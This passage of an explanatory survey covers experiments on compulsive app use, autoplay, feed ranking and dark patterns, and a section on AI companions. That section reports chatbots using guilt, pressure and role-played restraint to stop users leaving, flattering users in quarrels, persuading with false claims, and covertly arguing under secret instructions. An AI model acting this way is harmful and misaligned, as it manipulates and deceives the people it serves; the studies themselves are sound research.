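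People with neither the bonus nor the limits still underestimated their future use of the apps by about six minutes a day, although the survey had just shown them their recent use and offered them money for accurate predictions. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, and they correctly predicted that its effect would outlast the payments. If using the apps less makes it easier to use them less later, they had a reason to start cutting back before the payments began, but hardly anybody did. The early reduction was about 12 per cent of what a person who fully took the habit into account would have made.

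### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

*Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, about twice the 16 per cent by which the limits reduced it. The larger figure comes from a mathematical model in which people, at the moment of choice, act as if each hour on the apps were worth somewhat more than they would have said in advance. This extra amount is the temptation, measured in dollars per hour.

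The bonus shows how strongly people respond to money. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so if the response is proportional, each dollar reduces it by 22.4 minutes. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that they did this by removing all temptation, which gives:

Temptation = 24.3 ÷ 22.4 ≈ $1.09 per hour

Habit then enlarges the effect. From the way the bonus wore off, the model implies that one minute less per day in one three-week period leads directly to 0.34 minutes less in the next and 0.10 less in the one after. Over all later periods this adds up to about 0.49 minutes. Someone who permanently lost the temptation would therefore use the apps 24 minutes less at first, then another 12 or so because her habit had weakened, then another 6, and so on:

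Long-run reduction = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Since average use was 153 minutes, 48 minutes is 31 per cent of it.

The experiment allows one check on this last step. On these figures, the effect of the limits should have grown to about 40 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly and was 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note the conflict and suggest that people lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. Either may be true, but the 48-minute figure is still an unconfirmed forecast, unlike the measured 22 minutes.

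The forecast could also be too low. The limits probably did not remove all temptation, because many people extended them when they ran out. Most of the paper's alternative calculations also give a larger share than 31 per cent. The model leaves out any effect of one person's use on her friends' use, though they may have less reason to look if she posts less.

A more philosophical assumption is that advance choices show what people really want, just as the reflective self is always right in the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues. This is usually reasonable, but not always. If Marta sets a half-hour limit in the morning and overrides it that night because her sister has just posted pictures of a new baby, the evening decision is the better one.

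Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song on the same experiment, reports that the model attributes less than 10 minutes of use a day to self-control problems for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. "Compulsive use" might fairly describe the second group but not the first. Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The paper puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them.

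### Paying people to leave

If people use an app against their better judgement, we might expect them to feel better when they leave it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the six weeks before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, many times more than any earlier such experiment. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

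A randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for all six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just to please the researchers. Over the remaining five weeks, between 15 and 20 per cent of the six-week group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 per cent of the one-week group.

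At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. In a review of 419 trials, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, four or five times the Facebook effect. The Instagram result is also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes the researchers tested.

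Other experiments found effects of similar size. In an earlier study by some of the same economists, four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The bonus in *Digital Addiction* raised wellbeing by the same amount, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate, but had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

Some groups may gain more than others from leaving a platform. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, and the benefits of leaving Facebook were concentrated among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are better treated as hypotheses for another study than as findings.

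Participants who let the researchers track their phones spent most of the time they gained on other apps. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The experiment therefore compares using Facebook and Instagram with using alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube or a web browser, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

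Participants also left while most of their friends stayed. Someone who leaves alone misses invitations as well as quarrels, and might feel quite different if the whole group left together. Wellbeing is also only an indirect guide to autonomy. After leaving, a person may be glad to have her evenings free without feeling any happier, or may feel calmer and still be eager to return.

### The next episode

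Netflix's autoplay feature starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), led by Brennan Schaffner, tested this feature with 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. A random half switched autoplay off for between 10 and 17 days, and a browser extension checked that it stayed off. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, which European and Californian privacy laws have made possible, and passed them to the researchers. The records covered the study and the six months before it.

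Without autoplay, Netflix viewers watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Schaffner called the five-second countdown "hardly enough time" for viewers to think about why they had opened Netflix. The results fit this explanation, since switching autoplay off changed when people stopped watching but not how long they waited before starting another session.

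It is less clear how many of the 21 minutes people had not wanted to watch. Before the study, participants generally felt in control of their time on Netflix, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience made up for its drawbacks. Some of the difference may come from episodes that played while the viewer was asleep, which would not be a loss of autonomy. The sample was also small, and participants shared their accounts with about two other people on average. The researchers had excluded anyone who had ever switched autoplay off, so the people who disliked it most were missing.

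The paper nevertheless describes autoplay as a manipulative design that can harm users. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a setting most people never touch substantially affects how long they watch. A better test of autonomy would be to show people their own viewing times with and without autoplay, then ask which setting they want to keep.

*WatchLens* (2026) describes an experimental video site whose operators can change the recommendations beside a video without changing the home page, video collection or layout. In a user study, recommending similar videos led people to watch for longer and to stop after a single video less often. As with autoplay, longer viewing does not show whether people were glad to have watched more.

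### Asking people what they want to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This question comes closer to measuring a second-order desire than a click does.

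People rated the tweets that Twitter had picked slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the ranking served their stated wishes about as well as date order, or a little better. This is some evidence against Brown's claim that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. But people liked Twitter's selection of political tweets less than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Authors in the political selection also expressed much more anger, and the ranking favoured political tweets that were hostile to the reader's opponents. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so at least for politics, the ranking that kept people on the site longer showed them tweets they said they wanted less.

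Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person by sorting the same twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want may therefore mean they see less that challenges them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

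Nobody used this third feed, so we don't know how it would affect time spent or how people would feel about it after a month. It was also drawn from very few posts, about half of them selected by engagement ranking, whereas a company could search millions of posts for a civil argument from the other side.

The study is also relevant to the simulated news recommender that learned to polarize its readers. People felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading a tweet picked by Twitter's ranking than after reading a recent one. This effect may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues (2023) on the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds, which found no significant effect on people's feelings towards the other side over periods of up to three months.

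### A reminder to go to bed

A change that seems certain to help users can go wrong. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, each under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should get some sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the records of 200,000 users, half of them from this group.

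During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with boosted reminders than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Only about 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. If the reminders caused the whole difference, people who got one because of the experiment nearly doubled their late-night viewing. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

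Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the reminders. Before the campaign, it had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. When the boost put a celebrity on their screens, they watched, and the recommender adjusted their feeds in response. After the campaign, these feeds contained larger shares of games, anime and sports, which the same viewers tend to watch, and smaller shares of books, cars and news. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same.

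Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly increased viewing. It is less clear that changes to the feed explain the increase. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of recommendations, and the share of celebrity entertainment barely changed. These changes seem too small to have kept so many people up. Later viewing might also have changed the feed. If people who watch at three in the morning prefer games and anime, then anything that kept users up later would change the mix of recommendations.

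Luo and colleagues say the new feeds better matched users' hidden preferences, but they infer those preferences from what people watched. The platform ran the campaign because it believed late-night viewing was bad for people. A survey the next morning could have shown whether viewers were pleased with the new videos or wished they had gone to bed.

### The sceptic's case

*Digital Addiction* found that time limits saved people 22 minutes a day, but that they spent about 12 more minutes on other apps. They also reported spending roughly four more minutes on the original services on other devices, although that estimate is uncertain. This would leave a saving of about six minutes, so a sceptic could accept nearly all of these measurements and still conclude that the problem is small. But participants never said they wanted less of everything. They wanted to cut Facebook by about a fifth and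 use music and podcast apps slightly more, so total phone time is the wrong measure of whether the limits helped them. With the bonus, people did not detectably move to other apps.

The participants were also unusual. The advertisement for *Digital Addiction* reached 3.3 million people, and 26,101 of them clicked on it. In the experiment that asked people to leave Facebook or Instagram, fewer than one in a hundred of those invited completed it. But the *Digital Addiction* advertisement did not mention phone use, so it had no special appeal for people desperate to cut down. When the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, their estimate of self-control problems rose. A more serious limitation is that the study covered only adults and took place in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.

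The wellbeing results are weaker because they rely on self-report, and people paid to give up an app may feel they ought to be happier. This is much less of a problem for the results on time spent, which come from phones and company records.

The small average effects on wellbeing may mean that these services do little harm to almost anyone, or that a minority benefits a lot from cutting down while the many satisfied users gain nothing. In *Digital Addiction*, the effects on a combined survey score were two to three times as large for people who had wanted to restrict their use or had reported more signs of addiction at the start, which favours the second explanation. But in the later deactivation study, heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users.

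The best reason to doubt that people strongly want limits is that only about 5 per cent of the *Digital Addiction* sample already used an app to limit their phone use. The lost time may not matter much to them, existing tools may be too easy to override, or people may not know that they have them. The experiment cannot settle this, because its surveys walked people through setting a limit, and fewer would have set one through a button in a menu.

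### Comparing the remedies

These studies measured different things over different periods, so the following figures give only a rough comparison.

| Change | People studied | Period | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits people set for themselves | 1,933 | 12 weeks | 22 minutes a day less on six apps |
| Autoplay switched off | 76 | 10–17 days | 21 minutes a day less on Netflix |
| A pause before an app opens | 280 | 6 weeks | People closed the app after 36% of pauses |
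| Leaving Facebook | 19,857 | 5 weeks | 37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 9 less on all apps |
| Sleep reminders in the feed | 200,000 | 8 days | 15% more late-night use |

Self-set limits have the best support as a remedy for compulsive use because people wanted the reduction, not because of how many minutes they cut. They chose the limits in advance, kept them for weeks and were willing to give up money for them. The Netflix viewers, by contrast, switched off autoplay because the researchers told them to.

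Most time limits built into phones are easy to ignore because they let users continue immediately, but a limit that users can't override will eventually lock someone out of a message they need. Allcott and colleagues suggest a short delay as a compromise. If users have to wait two minutes for more time, they may be less tempted because the activity is no longer immediate. The researchers plan to report separately on which of the delays in their experiment worked best.

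The pause in the table relies on the same idea. The app "one sec" asks people to take a breath when they open an app such as Instagram, then offers to close it. According to a summary on the website My Teens World, attempts to open such apps fell by about 37 per cent between the first week and the end of the study, and the offer to close the app mattered more than the wait. Comparing people with their own first week is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, since enthusiasm for any app tends to fade. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) tested another kind of interruption. In a laboratory, 84 people watched short videos for up to half an hour, with an app that could show some of them their own live image. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

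Defaults affect people who would never look for a setting. Netflix turns autoplay on for everyone, and viewers can turn it off only through a web browser, although most participants in the study usually watched on a television. A company or a legislature could reverse the default, or give everyone a time limit that they could change. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have set such a limit at 30 minutes of social media a day. None of these experiments tested a default limit, and one of 30 minutes would not suit the many participants who were content with much more. Like autoplay, a default limit would also work partly through inertia, so some people would keep a limit they did not want because changing it was a nuisance. Asking people to choose their own limit when they install an app avoids this and is closer to what *Digital Addiction* tested.

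## Experiments with chatbots and AI companions

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product offered as a friend, partner or confidant. Unlike a video feed, which starts the next clip whatever Marta says, it can reply to her. If she says at half past ten that she is going to bed, it may answer that it will be lonely without her.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe chatbot behaviors that invite people to treat the program as someone who cares. The chatbot talks about its own feelings in the first person, names and mirrors the user's emotions, remembers earlier conversations, and presents what it does as help. They argue that the harm rarely lies in a single sentence, since the same comforting words can console one person and trap another. If so, researchers will miss a good deal if they read a chatbot's replies one at a time, and they need to follow people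 for weeks, as some have done. Others have studied the brief moment when a user says goodbye to a chatbot, which has no equivalent in a feed.

### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots, even though they don't have to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and more often in long conversations than in short ones. A farewell marks the moment when a company's customer is about to leave, and unlike a click, it gives researchers a statement of what the person wants to do.

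De Freitas and colleagues then tested six companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. At PolyBuzz, 59 per cent of replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving. The figure was 57 per cent at Talkie, 31 at Replika, 27 at Character.ai and 14 at Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation, used none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; the figure for all six apps is 31 per cent.

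No real user was leaving in these conversations, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A possessive reply may therefore reflect the creator's idea of a jealous boyfriend rather than a company's plan to keep its customers. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

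To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, then pick a farewell to send. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies, and how long people stayed when Jessie used it. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics.

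| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
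| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's claim that they raised engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, and the baseline was very low, with only about one message sent for every four plain goodbyes. The most effective tactic kept people 82 seconds longer. The researchers told participants when to send the farewell, so these people had not decided to leave on their own. Still, in a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people repeated that they were going, which suggests that most of those who kept typing did want to leave.

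Jessie's "one more thing" reply kept people chatting by making them curious. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a plain goodbye. The reply worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an emotional bond. Anger played a part with the other tactics. Angrier people sent more messages but did not stay longer, which is consistent with people complaining and then leaving. The evidence for these links between feelings and staying is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the replies themselves, because the experiment did not randomly assign people to feel curious or angry.

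Many people were just being polite. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm suggested talking again after eight in the evening.

### Tricks, pressure and pretend force

De Freitas and colleagues call all of these tactics manipulation. The user can see these tactics, so on Susser and colleagues' account they count as manipulation only if she doesn't realise that the reply is meant to keep her from leaving. Noggle's idea of trickery, and the wider definition that adds pressure, are better at distinguishing the tactics from one another.

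When a user says goodbye, the chatbot's promise of one more thing is the best candidate for a trick, because it makes her curious even if the chatbot has nothing particular to say. A similar line offers to show her a selfie that the chatbot took today, although it has no face to photograph. "I need you" is also a trick, since as far as anyone knows the software doesn't need anyone, but it works partly by pressure, because it makes leaving feel unkind. Demanding an answer is simply pressure, and ignoring the farewell is a weaker form of it.

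The most common of the six tactics is a remark like "You're leaving already?", which a good host might also say to a departing guest. A stricter definition of manipulation that excluded such remarks would lower the 37 per cent considerably.

The reply in which the chatbot role-plays grabbing the user's arm does not meet Wertheimer's test for coercion, even though it sounds coercive, because the grab was only described and the button for ending the conversation still worked. Some people find this kind of role-play embarrassing, and others find it annoying.

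In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they were using the app. They rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Their inclination to give up the app averaged 70 points out of 100 after the needy reply and 74 after the grabbing reply, compared with 46 after the neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply scored 43, so it did not make people more inclined to leave. Competition may therefore eliminate the crudest tactics but not this one, which is the most effective.

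### A month of conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

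Over the month, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voices and topics but not how long people talked. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, would probably feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

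The randomized part of the study found small differences, and not the ones a critic of human-like chatbots would predict. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. But the expressive voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so holding time constant removes part of the voice's effect and makes the comparison a little unreliable.

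Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's warmth. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in these numbers that leads from replies that avoid a relationship to replies that seek one, and added some multiple of it:

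New activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions differed in λ, a setting that controlled the chatbot's warmth. At +1, the warmest setting, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. At 0 the model was unchanged, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

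Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between wanting and liking. In addiction research, wanting is the drive to seek something out and liking is the pleasure it gives. The two normally go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less.

People's liking for the warm versions faded, but their wanting did not. In the first conversation, they found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder than people with a cold one when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, although they felt less and less understood by the one they had. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional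 or social health after a month.

The paper classifies 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their wanting rose while their liking fell. This figure is easy to misread because the classification's four groups cover everybody, so even a slight change in the two scores can put a person in one of them. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

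There are other reasons to interpret the evidence of wanting cautiously. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and may have resembled what people feel at the end of a holiday. The researchers also set the timetable, so they could not see whether participants would have come back more often on their own. Wanting something while enjoying it less also does not by itself amount to compulsion, since someone may keep visiting an old friend whose stories have become dull and be glad to do so. To identify Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they wished they wanted the chatbot less.

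Attachment and appeal both peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at 0.28. People noticed when the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations, but this had almost no effect on how they felt about it.

Companies often train chatbots on people's approval of single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. Such training can encourage dependence even if no one intends it.

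*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) adds a comparison that Fang's trial lacked, between people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks and a control group. Those who gave up AI became less lonely than the control group, and were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using it again. Most had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to it. In the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, most of the freed time went to other apps. The statistical evidence from the AI study is modest, though, and people who give something up for a study may expect to feel better.

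The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later, when only 439 responded. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But people who were already withdrawing from others may have been the ones who kept using the chatbot.

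### Flattery

A chatbot can also appeal to users by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

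Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. For a random half, the chatbot treated their behaviour as justified. Compared with the other half, these participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher, according to the preprint.

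The researchers had instructed the comparison group's chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Some of it may come from people who gave in to unfair criticism. A third chatbot that asked about both sides of the quarrel would have separated these effects. The title's claim that flattery "promotes dependence" is also strong, given that participants had a single conversation and then answered a question about future use.

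Even so, flattery threatens autonomy because people may not recognise it. Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. In another of the experiments, 801 people read advice about an imagined dispute, and attributing the advice to an AI rather than a human made no difference to their judgments. Labelling advice as coming from an AI is therefore unlikely to help much. Telling people that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone would be more useful, but these experiments did not test a label of that kind. At the end of the live chats, the researchers explained that they had chosen the chatbot's stance in advance but, like Sabour and colleagues, they apparently did not repeat their questions afterwards.

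### Persuasion in the open

Chatbots can change people's minds, and they are now better at it than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved people about 14 points towards its side. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8 points, and professional canvassers moved them 7. The debaters had picked the topics and prepared for three weeks. They then spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

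The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of what they read that was false.

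The AI also got people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

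### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Those participants could see that somebody was arguing with them. A more common fear is that a chatbot will change its users' politics without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own chatbot service and paying 3,160 American voters to use it. After people had four weeks to get used to the service, a random group received a version with secret instructions. For the next eight weeks, it was to argue briefly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Some of the people with an ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

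The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the hidden group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those they reached was:

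0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

The hidden and open arguments differed in timing as well as secrecy, so the weaker effect of the hidden ones does not show that secrecy makes persuasion weak. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg's follow-up shows how much persuasion can fade. Among people whose last opening came within a day of the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14, about two fifths of the open figure. This comparison is rough because people who talked about money that day may differ from the rest.

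In a smaller test before the same study's main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. Users could not see these instructions.

| Test | How the subject came up | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments about basic income, over eight weeks | The chatbot looked for openings | 0.034 |
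| Slanted account of social media, one task | The researchers set the topic | 0.168 |
| Open argument about basic income, one conversation | The researchers set the topic | 0.36 |

The slanted account had five times the effect of the hidden arguments, and much of that effect remained three weeks later. The ratio is approximate because the issues and survey questions differed, but it suggests that a hidden aim can work reasonably well when the subject is already being discussed. The advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since their hidden goal concerned the decision the person was discussing.

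For political opinions, the evidence now points to open persuasion as a greater threat than hidden influence, contrary to what Susser and colleagues' emphasis on the latter might suggest. A company that wants its chatbot's slant to go unnoticed has to keep the arguments short and rare, which also keeps them weak. Even with such restrained arguments, people in the hidden group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A clumsier attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the public noticed at once.

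People also seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showing that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 per cent, users asked for advice on how to vote. People also ask chatbots which fitness tracker to buy and whether to apologise to a sister. A chatbot that recommends a tracker for a secret commission seems a more serious danger than one that inserts a remark about basic income into a recipe.

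Even when persuasion is open, someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy may not know that a quarter of its factual claims are wrong. On Noggle's account, a persuader tricks people if it gets them to believe things it has reason to think are false. The size of an effect also doesn't measure the loss of autonomy. If the 21 points came from good arguments that people understood, nobody lost any autonomy, whereas the 1 point, if it is real, came from people who changed their minds without knowing that anyone was trying to change them.

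### What developers can measure

Several of these studies produced tools that a company could use on its own chatbot. OpenAI's researchers helped develop the automated classifiers in Fang's trial, which scan conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. Cheng's test measures how often a model endorses what users have done. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. This would catch a slant in the answers given to everyone, but might miss one in the answers given only to certain users.

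*CoMPASS* (2026) tests how a model behaves over a whole conversation with a simulated user who withdraws from other people, comes to depend almost completely on the chatbot and treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. The test measures whether the model encourages this. Its designers deliberately chose extreme behaviour so that people who disagree about the value of AI companions could still agree on what counts as a bad reply. As a result, a model could pass easily and still have the moderate, pleasant warmth that produced the most attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. To detect that, a company would have to give some of its users a less warm version for a month and ask both groups how they feel about the time they spent using the chatbot.

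## Observations of coercive design: forced consent, blocked exits and services people cannot leave

On the evening of the brake video, Marta gave up trying to close her account because the app made it too difficult. Researchers and officials study how common such obstacles are by using real websites and apps as a customer would and recording what they find. Their evidence is mostly about external autonomy, people's ability to act on their decisions.

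### How auditors count dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface that tricks or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) published the first large count of dark patterns in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They built a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to examine about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. It looked for product pages, chose a size or colour, put the product in the basket and went on towards the checkout, but never bought anything. It saved about 13 million pieces of text from buttons, banners and messages.

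After the researchers removed duplicates, software sorted the remaining text into about 10,000 groups of similar wording, putting messages like "only 3 left in stock" together. One researcher picked out 1,768 groups to examine more closely. Two researchers then coded 200 of these and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them coded the remaining groups.

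"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11 per cent of the sites it crawled. The most common were low-stock messages (632) and countdown timers (393). To check the timers, the crawler revisited the sites every four hours for five days. It found that 157 timers were fake, because they restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after they ran out.

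Consumer authorities use a simpler method, the sweep, in which officials from many countries check the same kind of website at about the same time. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, reports that officials from 27 authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions in early 2024. About 76 per cent had at least one dark pattern and nearly 67 per cent had several, according to the National Law Review. In a parallel sweep, privacy authorities encountered at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of sites and apps when they tried to protect their privacy or find information about it.

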